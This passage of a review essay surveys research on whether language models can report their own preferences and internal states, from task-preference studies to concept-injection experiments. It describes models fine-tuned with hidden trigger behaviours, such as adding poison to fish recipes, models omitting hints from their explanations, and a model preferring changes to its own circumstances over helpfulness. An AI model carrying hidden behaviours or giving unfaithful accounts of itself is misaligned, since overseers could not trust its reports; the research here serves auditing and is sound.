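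These two trends may be one. If a model ranks three questions in a fixed order and prefers each to the next by 60 to 40, sampling one answer per pair produces a cycle by chance about 22% of the time, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. If the model prefers each question to the next by 90 to 10, the rate drops to about 2%, even though its ranking is the same. Position bias also creates cycles. On the jobs, the correlation between cycles and capability was only −0.25 (p = 0.42) after Wang and colleagues excluded the seven models with the strongest position biases.

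The strength of a preference also depends on how a model has to answer. In a small study posted on a forum, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, from writing a short poem to planning nuclear sabotage, without having to do them. Whether a task ranked above or below "Do nothing" was the same in free text and in a fixed format, but some ratings changed substantially in size. In free text the models could also decline to choose, and they often did when they disliked both tasks.

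### Whether models report these aversions

Wang and colleagues did not ask the models whether they avoid tasks involving unwelcome truths, long dull lists or real estate, so their results provide no direct evidence on whether a model can report how much these features affect its choices.

Developers also measure task preferences for their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two tests. In one, Anthropic varied a single dimension of a task, such as difficulty or harmfulness, and recorded how often the model preferred the task to a fixed set of others. In the other, the model chose between pairs drawn from 3,640 realistic tasks. Mythos 5.1 preferred tasks that had high stakes, called for invention or let it influence the outcome. Its favourites included problems about AI alignment and introspection, and urgent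 requests for personal help. Its least preferred tasks involved sabotage, intimidation and misinformation.

Anthropic does not compare these choices with the model's own account of which tasks it prefers, and does not say that the model had to do the tasks it chose. In separate interviews about its circumstances, Mythos 5.1 said in 89.8% of responses that its reports were unreliable because it lacks strong introspective abilities. These statements are not evidence for or against the accuracy of its reports. The model also gave a similar caveat, that training may have made it answer positively, which Anthropic suspects comes from discussions of the problem in the training data.

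Another of Anthropic's tests does collect reasons along with choices. Mythos 5.1 had to choose between a change to its own circumstances, such as being able to end conversations, and an improvement in its helpfulness. It chose the change in 25% of cases, and in 71% of those responses it argued that the change would benefit users. When Anthropic removed the responses with such arguments, the rate fell to 13%. But this separates choices made for the users' sake from the others only if the stated reasons are the real ones, which the test does not establish. (Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare section of its card.)

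An aversion to harmful tasks would be a poor test of self-report, because anyone who knows how developers train these models could guess it. An aversion to telling unwelcome truths would be a better test. A model that based its answer on its public description as honest and helpful would presumably deny having this aversion, so guessing would be a less likely explanation if a model admitted to it.

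### Where the preferences come from

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Developers reward models for doing dull work, so training should not make them avoid it, and no developer has an obvious reason to discourage work on real estate. Other preferences on their list, including those for helpful answers and against harmful ones, do fit the usual aims of training. They also suggest that models may avoid unwelcome truths as a side effect of training on human approval.

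Training can produce a preference that no developer intended. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show how this can happen with opinions. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied the share of training answers that came from one group from 0% to 100%.

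On questions covered by the training, the models sided with the more common group even more often than the training answers did. This happened with all five sequences of training methods that Liu and colleagues tried, though less when the models reasoned before answering. The lean also carried over, more weakly, to questions that the training had not covered. Further training on balanced data removed the lean when the models learned to imitate example answers, but left it almost unchanged when the method taught them to favour one answer over another. Smaller models also picked up the lean from larger ones through training material that contained no explicit opinion questions.

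An unnoticed bias in the training data could therefore grow, spread to related cases and survive later training. An aversion to real estate might have started this way, which would explain why it has no obvious purpose. Liu and colleagues studied survey opinions, not choices between tasks, so they show only that this could happen.

Even a developer with full access to the training data may not know the cause. Anthropic says it is unclear why some Claude models choose changes to their own circumstances more often than others do. Task preferences can also disappear between versions. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, unlike earlier models, shows no aversion to tasks presented coldly or contemptuously. To find out which preferences come from post-training, researchers would need to give the same choices to models that have not been through it, and Wang and colleagues did not have access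 to any.

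## Random preferences trained into a model and then reported

A model can often report an ordinary preference correctly by guessing what most people want. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a randomly chosen preference into the model. Common sense then doesn't help the model guess, because it is as likely to prefer small condos with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings. Buchanan and Foster came close to this when they trained attitudes to risk into Llama 3.1 8B, but they never asked the model to describe those attitudes.

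### Attitudes to risk learned from examples

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of either risk-seeking or risk-averse economic decisions, without describing the attitude behind them. When asked, the models could say which attitude they had learned, both in multiple-choice questions and in their own words. Models trained to get the user to say a certain word could also report that behaviour. When different personas had learned different behaviours, the models matched each behaviour to the right persona.

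A fixed assumption about AI systems, such as that they are cautious, could not have produced correct answers for both the risk-seeking and the risk-averse models. But an attitude to risk has only two directions, so a guess would be right half the time. A model could also report the direction correctly without being able to report how much risk it would accept for a given return.

### One hundred fictional choosers

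Plunkett and colleagues adapted this method to test whether models can report numbers. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to invent 100 choosers, each of whom makes one type of decision. For example, Macbeth buys condos and Thor buys refrigerators. The options in each type of decision differ on five attributes. The experiment has five steps.

1. For each chooser, draw five weights at random between −100 and 100. A negative weight means that the chooser wants less of the attribute.
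2. Make 50 pairs of options per chooser and work out which option scores higher on those weights. The fictional choosers are perfectly consistent and always take it.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all 5,000 choices. The models see the options and the answers but never the weights.
4. Have the models choose between 50 new pairs per chooser, each in a separate conversation at temperature zero. A logistic choice model fitted to these answers gives the weights in use.
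5. In further conversations, show the models ten more pairs per chooser and ask for the five weights in place of a choice. The average of the ten answers is the report.

Step 4 is necessary because fine-tuning may not fully instill the intended weights, and an honest report should match the weights a model actually uses. The separate conversations stop a model from inferring the weights from its earlier choices.

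### One chooser from training to report

One of the choosers is the fictional spy Jason Bourne, who buys central vacuum systems. The two systems below come from the paper, but the random weights and the ranges that put the attributes on a common scale are invented.

| Attribute | System A | System B | A minus B, as a share of the range | Random weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.47 | −40 | +18.8 |
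| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | +0.15 | +70 | +10.5 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | +0.40 | +20 | +8.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | +0.40 | −85 | −34.0 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | +0.20 | +30 | +6.0 |
| Sum | | | | | +9.3 |

This Bourne likes noise and dislikes long hoses. The sum is positive, so the training example consists of the two systems and the answer "A". After 50 examples like this, the model might choose and report as follows. These numbers are also invented, and the weights in use are rescaled to match the others.

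| Attribute | Random weight | Weight in use | Reported weight | Common-sense guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power | −40 | −5 | +50 | +80 |
| Noise | +70 | +30 | −30 | −40 |
| Dirt capacity | +20 | +45 | +30 | +40 |
| Hose reach | −85 | −50 | −40 | +40 |
| Filtration | +30 | +60 | +50 | +60 |

In this example, the weights the model uses correlate with the random weights at 0.86, with the reported weights at 0.55 and with the common-sense guess at −0.13. The first two figures are close to GPT-4o's results in the real experiment. The model correctly reports that a long hose counts against a system, which common sense would not suggest. But it also reports that noise counts against a system, when its choices favor noisier ones.

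### How accurate the reports were

Plunkett and colleagues ran three experiments, which produced these correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports and weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original models' reports and the same weights in use | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports and weights in use, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
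| Reports and native weights | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports and native weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had not learned the random preferences, are a control for common-sense guesses. Fine-tuning did not instil the random weights perfectly, so the weights in use could still lean towards ordinary tastes, in which case a sensible guess would be partly right. As guesses at those weights, the original models' reports were useless for GPT-4o-mini and of very little use for GPT-4o.

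A correlation of 0.54 is modest. If the reported and actual weights both followed a bell curve centred on zero, a reported weight would have the right sign about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In roughly a third of cases, the model would report a preference for more of something when its choices favour less, or the reverse.

Some of the shortfall could be measurement error, because the weights in use are estimated from only 50 choices. The first row of the table limits how much of the shortfall this could explain. Even if measurement error were the only reason the weights in use differ from the random weights, removing it would raise GPT-4o's 0.54 to about 0.64 (0.54 divided by 0.84).

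The reports are about general weights, so they do not conflict with Freedman and Toni's findings about drivers. They are also about the preferences of characters. GPT-4o may have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings in much the same way that it learned that Macbeth killed Duncan. That would still be impressive, since no training example stated the preference, but it is less clearly knowledge of the model's own decision-making. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that the design rules out common sense and inference from visible choices, but leaves open whether fine-tuning instilled the reports along with the preferences. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility. (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeats the design in open models to look for the mechanism.)

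### Practice at reporting

In the second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, this time on correct reports. They trained each model on one report for each of 50 choosers, then tested its reports of the weights for the other 50. The researchers repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results. Accuracy rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which corresponds to the right sign about 77% of the time by the same bell-curve calculation.

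The researchers used the original random weights as the correct answers, although the weights the models actually used would have been more accurate. The two differ partly because fine-tuning left some common-sense preferences in place. Training on the actual weights might have taught the models to report those preferences, and the researchers wanted to be sure that any improvement came from something else.

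Fifty examples are few compared with the 5,000 choices that instilled the preferences. They can't have given the models the weights of the other 50 choosers, so the extra accuracy must come from information that the models already had but did not fully express. The examples may have improved the models' access to those weights or clarified the question.

Plunkett and colleagues ask the model "how heavily" it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. A model could take this to mean importance and answer +60 for an attribute it strongly avoids, when the scoring requires −60. About half of the random weights are negative, so the training examples show that the sign indicates direction. They also show that strange answers are acceptable, which might keep a model from toning down a report that Macbeth likes low ceilings. Plunkett and colleagues give only overall correlations, which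 do not separate errors of sign from errors of size.

To find out, researchers could train a second set of models on reports with the weights shuffled between choosers. These models would learn the format, including the use of negative numbers, but not how to match a report to a preference. If their accuracy also rose, learning the format would explain at least some of the improvement.

### Native weights

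The third experiment used 100 new choosers, such as Jean Valjean choosing between breakfast cereals. The models had no training on these choosers' preferences, so the weights behind their choices were native. Plunkett and colleagues estimated these weights from 100 choices per chooser and compared them with the weights the models reported, before and after training on correct reports for the original 100 choosers.

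Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This matters because most of the preferences people want to know about are native, since people already know which preferences they have just trained into a model.

But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could again help the model give an accurate report. Suppose the model chooses cereals with more fibre and a lower price for Valjean. It could do so from general ideas about cereal and about a poor man in nineteenth-century France. Asked for the weights, it could use the same ideas to report them accurately without any information about its own choices. Another model with similar ideas might report those weights just as accurately.

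Plunkett and colleagues do not report the obvious control for the native weights, which is to have a different model guess them. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the 0.71 reflects self-knowledge.

The improvement is stronger evidence than the final score, because the models had the same common sense before the training. The correct reports in the training data were random numbers, and copying their strangeness would have made the native reports worse, so the models did not simply learn to give strange answers. The gain could still come from a better understanding of the scale. If a model avoids expensive cereals but reports a weight of +60 on price, changing the sign makes the report much more accurate, even if the model has learned nothing new about itself.

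### How well people do

Psychologists encountered the common-sense problem decades earlier. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. The models that recommended hotels similarly left list position out of their reasons.

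Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause them, so their explanations are right only when the real cause is a plausible one. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. They varied five facts about the applicant, including her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant and then said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the application, predicted the influence of each fact from a one-line description.

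For judgements of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94, but the outsiders' predictions did slightly better, at 0.98. For how much they liked her and how sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Each correlation rests on only five facts and on averages across people, so the study could have missed individuals who knew what had influenced them.

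Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggest that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. They apply the same test to reports of attribute weights. A stockbroker's account of how they weigh a company's earnings and growth may just repeat what stockbrokers learn in training, so researchers should check whether it predicts the stockbroker's choices better than the stockbroker's description of a colleague does. In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, the original GPT-4o serves as the outsider, and it has almost no basis for guessing the weights because they are random.

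Newer research is more favourable about people's ability to report their priorities. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The correlation between these reports and the weights inferred from their choices, calculated for each person and then averaged, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. When given a description of the first two studies, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

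Morris and colleagues also showed each of a group of outsiders all the choices one participant had made, and gave them a bonus for inferring that participant's weights accurately. The outsiders' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own 0.80 and 0.57. People therefore seem to know something about their weights that is not visible in their choices. They may learn it by observing the decision as it happens, but they could also draw on memories of past choices or beliefs about their own tastes. Morris and colleagues doubt that such memories and beliefs are the full explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

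Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models, at 0.74 and 0.75, come close to the best human result of about 0.80. The figures are not quite comparable, because the human ones average a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figures pool all 500 weights from the 100 choosers. Morris and colleagues also report standardised slopes for all participants together, which are more comparable to the models' figures.

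| | Average of individual correlations | Everyone together | Everyone together, without people who used one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, first study | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Homes, second study | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The last column matters because about half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute and could score almost perfectly just by naming it. Few of the models' choosers would have weights that simple. On the pooled measures, GPT-4o's 0.54 is within the human range even before any training on reporting.

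That doesn't mean that GPT-4o knows itself as well as people do, because the tests differed. The human participants had no practice at reporting, had to weigh nine attributes and described their own tastes. They could also remember the choices they had just made, whereas the models started each conversation afresh. The outsiders in Morris and colleagues' study saw 100 choices, but the original GPT-4o, as an outsider, saw none of the fine-tuned model's choices. A fairer outsider would be a second model that estimates the weights from 50 of Bourne's choices. Its estimates might well be more accurate than the fine-tuned model's reports, since those choices contain most of the information about the weights.

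Human accuracy also depends on the task. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods described by nine attributes and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that came first when estimated from their choices. However, 27 choices are too few to estimate nine weights precisely, so some of the others may have been right about themselves.

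### Other ways to train self-reports

Plunkett and colleagues knew the correct reports because they had set the weights themselves. For behaviour that nobody instilled, researchers need another source of correct answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got them by experimenting on the model. In one test, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that included a hint, then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model on the results to predict, from the question and the hint, whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

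The trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change. Training largely removed this failure to acknowledge hints, which earlier studies had also found in written reasoning.

Li and colleagues also trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B. Llama got both parts right 58.1% of the time, 25 percentage points below Qwen, which suggests that Qwen has an advantage in predicting itself. But the trained copy of Qwen can read the question, so it may simply work out what it would answer without the hint. Plunkett and colleagues call this shortcut self-simulation and consider it a very limited form of introspection. Self-simulation reveals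 what a model would do, which can be enough to show that a hint mattered, but it would not reveal how heavily the model weighs price against safety.

A second test asked models to describe which inputs activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. That model did no better than its closest relatives. A language model judging the descriptions gave it 76.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for the older Llama 3 8B, 77.1 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, and 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues conclude that models explain each other better when their internal activity is more alike, though the scores suggest that a close relative can explain a model as well as the model can explain itself.

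Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used no correct reports. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B to have seven hidden behaviours, such as switching to French after a rare string of characters or adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. They then trained a small add-on for each copy that makes the copy describe its own behaviour.

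- First, they run the model on up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data and on the same number of ordinary prompts. The average difference in internal activity just before the model answers serves as a signature of the behaviour.
- Next, they train the add-on to keep that signature active while the model answers general questions, such as whether there is anything unusual about how it responds. None of the questions mentions the behaviour.
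- During this training, a penalty discourages the model from acting out the behaviour, for example by answering in French when it should describe the habit in English.

The add-ons produced correct reports for all seven behaviours. An earlier method, Introspection Adapters, trains one add-on on many models with known behaviours and applies it to new models. Its success on the same seven behaviours ranged from near-perfect to zero, and where it failed, it confidently described behaviours the model did not have. *WaXup* (2026) tries to make this kind of shared add-on more robust by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned models to create more training cases.

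An auditor who has the fine-tuning data could often identify the behaviour by reading it. For example, nearly a third of the examples used to train the French habit have answers in French. The reports are more useful when a model generalises beyond its data, and Kutsyk and Zieliński found that they sometimes revealed broader harmful tendencies that were not obvious from the examples. But the add-on forces the behaviour's signature into the model's internal activity, so the method shows that a model can put this information into words with outside help, not that it would find the information by itself. The behaviours are also simple to state, unlike five weights between −100 and 100.

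A test can also make self-report look easier than it is. In one experiment from *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to answer prompts with randomly chosen words. It then got better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", without being trained on them. As in the experiment with the 100 choosers, the model couldn't use common sense to guess the answers, because they were random. But if the question repeats the original prompt, it could trigger the trained word directly, and that word would be the correct answer. Asking for attribute weights avoids this problem, because the models learned to answer "A" or "B" but had to report numbers.

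Models still struggle to report some things after training. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* trained models on four tasks, including chess puzzles and sorting lists, without letting them write out their reasoning. The models then had difficulty describing how they had done the tasks. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof et al., 2026) found that models can't summarise the range of answers they might give to a question, even after fine-tuning for that purpose. They succeeded only when the researchers sampled several of their answers and put them in the prompt, which gave the models the same evidence that an outsider would have.

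## Whether an accurate report shows access to internal states

Suppose a model that chooses vacuum systems for Jason Bourne prefers the noisy ones and says that noise counts in a system's favour. The report is correct, but the model could have got it right in at least four ways.

| Basis of the report | How it gives the right answer | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | The model says what buyers usually want | The priority is unusual, as this one is |
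| Past choices | The model sees its earlier choices in the conversation and works out the pattern | The earlier choices are missing or too few |
| A learned self-description | The training that made the model choose noisy systems also taught it that Bourne likes noise | The weight changes later but the description doesn't |
| Access to the process | Whatever makes noise count in the choice also shapes the report | The access is partial or inaccurate |

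Plunkett and colleagues ruled out the first with random weights and the second with separate conversations. Their results can't distinguish between the other two.

### When training causes both the choice and the report

In a forum post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) say self-reports should be grounded, meaning that a model reports a state because it is in that state. The usual test is to change the state and check whether the report changes too. But the intervention can change the report without acting through the state, which they call causal bypassing.

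- In a grounded report, training changes the weights and the weights shape the report.
- In a bypassed report, training changes the weights and also changes the report directly.

A model's report can match its choices even if the report doesn't depend on the internal states that guide those choices. For example, fine-tuning that makes a model risk-seeking might also separately store the fact that it is risk-seeking. The model would then keep reporting that it is risk-seeking even if it stopped being so. Similarly, a hint in a prompt can influence the model's answer and separately lead the model to mention the hint.

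To find out which kind of report the Bourne model gives, researchers would have to change the weight it puts on noise without changing what it has stored about Bourne's tastes, then ask it again. A grounded report would match the new weight. Further fine-tuning is too imprecise for this because it could change both. Morris and Plunkett conclude that tests of introspection are limited by how precisely researchers can intervene.

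Fine-tuning can't have stored a description of a model's native weights, the priorities it wasn't fine-tuned to have, so an accurate report of them can't come from such a description. But what the model read about Jean Valjean before the experiment could still shape both its choices of cereal and its report, so the two could match without the model having access to its internal states.

The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. Morris and Plunkett point out that training can't supply a stored description for every context, but a model that could examine its own process might describe a kind of decision that was new to it.

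### A causal link

Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes the most permissive standard, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two.

Comșa and Shanahan illustrate this with two cases. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times, something it can't do. They don't count this as introspection because the most plausible explanation is that the model was imitating how people describe their writing.

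In the second, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer. Because of this causal link, Comșa and Shanahan count the example as a minimal case of introspection. They don't require special access, partly because some philosophers argue that people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's.

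By this standard, a model could introspect on its attribute weights by reading its own choices in the conversation, because the weights cause the choices and the choices cause the report. A report based on a stored description that does not depend on the weights would not count as introspection, even if it were accurate.

### An advantage over outsiders

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider it too weak to require only that a report be accurate and caused by the state it describes. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, and their temperature caused their answer, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too.

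Their own standard is that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. It doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. The comparison is practical, since a self-report that is no better than an outsider's estimate doesn't save anyone the trouble of using an outsider.

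Song and colleagues then repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models. They asked each model for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

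A second study compared three kinds of judgement about the temperature at which a sentence was generated. A model judged a sentence it had just written, a sentence by the same model in a fresh conversation, or a sentence by a different model. None of these judgements was more accurate than guessing, and models had no advantage when judging themselves.

This is good evidence against introspection on temperature, but temperature is an unusual case. The software applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the network can detect the setting only through the text it produces. But attribute weights summarise something that happens inside the network. A model could be unable to report its temperature and still have some access to how heavily it weighs price.

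### Representing a state as a state

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set the highest standard. They consider an advantage over outsiders necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, the internal activity produced as it processes text. A model uses its hidden states when it labels a film review as positive, but nobody says that it is introspecting on its representation of the review. Singh and colleagues define introspection in the strong sense as a second-order process, meaning that its content concerns another state or process in the same system.

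They compare this with the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms. The strip tracks temperature reliably, but calling it a representation of temperature adds nothing to the explanation of how it works. Similarly, a feature inside a model could reliably trigger the sentence "my activations were altered" without representing the activations as activations.

Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test of whether one internal state represents another, since philosophers disagree about what makes something a representation. They suggest that there would be stronger evidence if a feature thought to represent "my processing is abnormal" responded to many kinds of abnormality, and if the model used it for something, such as hedging an answer. They also suggest checking whether the abnormality can be separated from whatever cue normally accompanies it.

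They state the first condition, privileged access, in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If t is the input, h(t) the hidden states and y(t) the correct label, then I(t; y(t)) should be low and I(h(t); y(t)) should be high. No ordinary run of a model could literally meet this condition, because the input fully determines the hidden states. Anyone with the input and enough computing power could run the model and recover whatever the hidden states contain. The condition makes sense only for an observer who can't do that, which makes it similar to the limit on computation that Song and colleagues impose.

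For attribute weights, the three standards require different experiments. The first requires evidence that the weights cause the report. The second requires comparing the model with an outsider who has the same resources. The third requires evidence about how the network produces the report, which correct answers alone cannot provide.

### Labels that a simple classifier can predict

Singh and colleagues also re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. The first resembles biofeedback, in which people learn to control their heart rate by watching a monitor. Ji-An and colleagues measured a model's hidden states as it read sentences, then divided the sentences into two groups according to those measurements. They showed the model some of the sentences with their group labels and had it label new ones. Success would suggest that the model can monitor its own activity.

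The labels may follow the meaning of the sentences, so a model could learn to predict them without monitoring its internal states. In one version, the measurement came from a classifier trained to detect wrongdoing. It would give "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" one label and the same sentence with "hated" the other. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the classifier, so that the measurement no longer matched the meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always giving the most common label.

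That control is demanding because the shuffled labels define an arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the model has to find it from a few hundred examples. A model that fails may still have access to quantities it uses, such as the weight it gives to a car's price.

A second control is easier to interpret. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false statements, for example that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, and measured how strongly the hidden states favoured the true answer (Nissan) or the false one. They sorted the results into three levels and had the models predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict it from two names, such as Nissan and Fiat, using only the network's encoding of each name before any processing.

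| Accuracy in predicting the level | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest level | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier given the subject and the false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier given the true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

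The classifiers predicted these levels better than the models in every column, which shows that the task doesn't require access to hidden states. The classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from only 30, so the table doesn't show that the classifiers are better learners. The models also did not predict the levels well. Similarly, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that standard benchmarks for methods that use one model to put another's internal activity into words can be solved without seeing that activity.

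Reports of attribute weights need the same control, a comparison with the predictions of an outsider who sees only the question. Reports of the 100 choosers' random weights pass this test, because the original models could hardly predict those weights. Reports of native weights have not yet been tested this way.

### Noticing an injected concept

The second kind of experiment changes a model's internal activity directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026) finds the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, for instance by comparing the model's activity on text in capital letters and in lower case. Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and has done so on some trials. Lindsey then adds the pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it notices an injected thought and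 what the thought is about.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting, according to the forum post *Introspection or entropy?* They rarely reported an injection when there was none.

Morris and Plunkett consider the injection experiment the only one they know of that deals with causal bypassing. A pattern for capital letters is unrelated to injection, so it is hard to see how it could directly cause a model to say that it had received an injection. If the model names the injected concept, that is much weaker evidence of access to its internal states, because a pattern for "bread" could just make it talk about bread.

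A commenter on their post objected that an injected concept could make a model say yes because that answer leads naturally to talking about the concept. The commenter compared this to a playwright who has bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" into a play. In a scene where a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything, the playwright has the patient say yes and then describe an aardvark. Lindsey responded by changing the prompt so that a model that answered no could also talk about a concept of its choice. The results were similar, which counts against the objection but doesn't rule it out.

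Singh and colleagues propose instead that models notice something odd but cannot tell whether it is in their activity or in the prompt. To test this, they added a condition that left the activity alone and filled the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi". In one version, the model could report an injection or nothing, while in the other it could also report that the prompt had been manipulated.

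| Model and permitted answers | Answer counted | Nothing done | Concept injected | Prompt manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, two answers | Injection | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two answers | Injection | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three answers | Injection | 17.2% | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three answers | Manipulated prompt | 20.4% | 30.0% | 37.1% |
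| Llama 3.1 70B, three answers | Injection | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three answers | Manipulated prompt | 22.3% | 37.6% | 27.7% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the researchers manipulated the prompt as when they really injected something. After a real injection, Llama 3.1 70B attributed the change to its activity about as often as to the prompt. Singh and colleagues tried many injection strengths and locations and reported the best results, so these figures favour the models.

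The answers of the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, may still contain some information about what happened. When it reported interference, it called the interference an injection about 34% of the time if nothing had happened, 38% if the prompt had been manipulated and 52% if there had been a real injection. But these rates vary widely between concepts and change with the wording of the question. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't inject anything into them.

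### Locating the injection

In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues published a harder version of the task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They marked ten positions in a prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The text was the same in every case, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". They read its answer from the scores for the first token, so the model couldn't use anything it had already written as evidence.

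| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and some labels worked much worse than others. When the positions were labelled with digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13.3% of trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, so a typical concept would probably give lower scores.

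The playwright objection is weak here, because the model answers with a position, such as 6, and has no chance to talk about bread. A general signal that something is odd would not be enough either, since the model has to identify where it is. The models rarely identified the position when the researchers put the concept's name in the text and injected nothing. Injecting random patterns of the same size also failed to produce accurate reports. Zou and colleagues traced the reports to a few components in each network. One group affects whether the model reports a position, and another affects which position it reports. Redirecting the second group to a different position usually changed the answer to match, which is evidence that the report depends on the internal signal.

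They argue that detecting an anomaly in one's own activity is a form of introspection, provided that the report is grounded and doesn't just translate the anomaly into words. Singh and colleagues would reply that a detector connected to an answer is no more introspective than a bimetallic strip that bends when the temperature changes.

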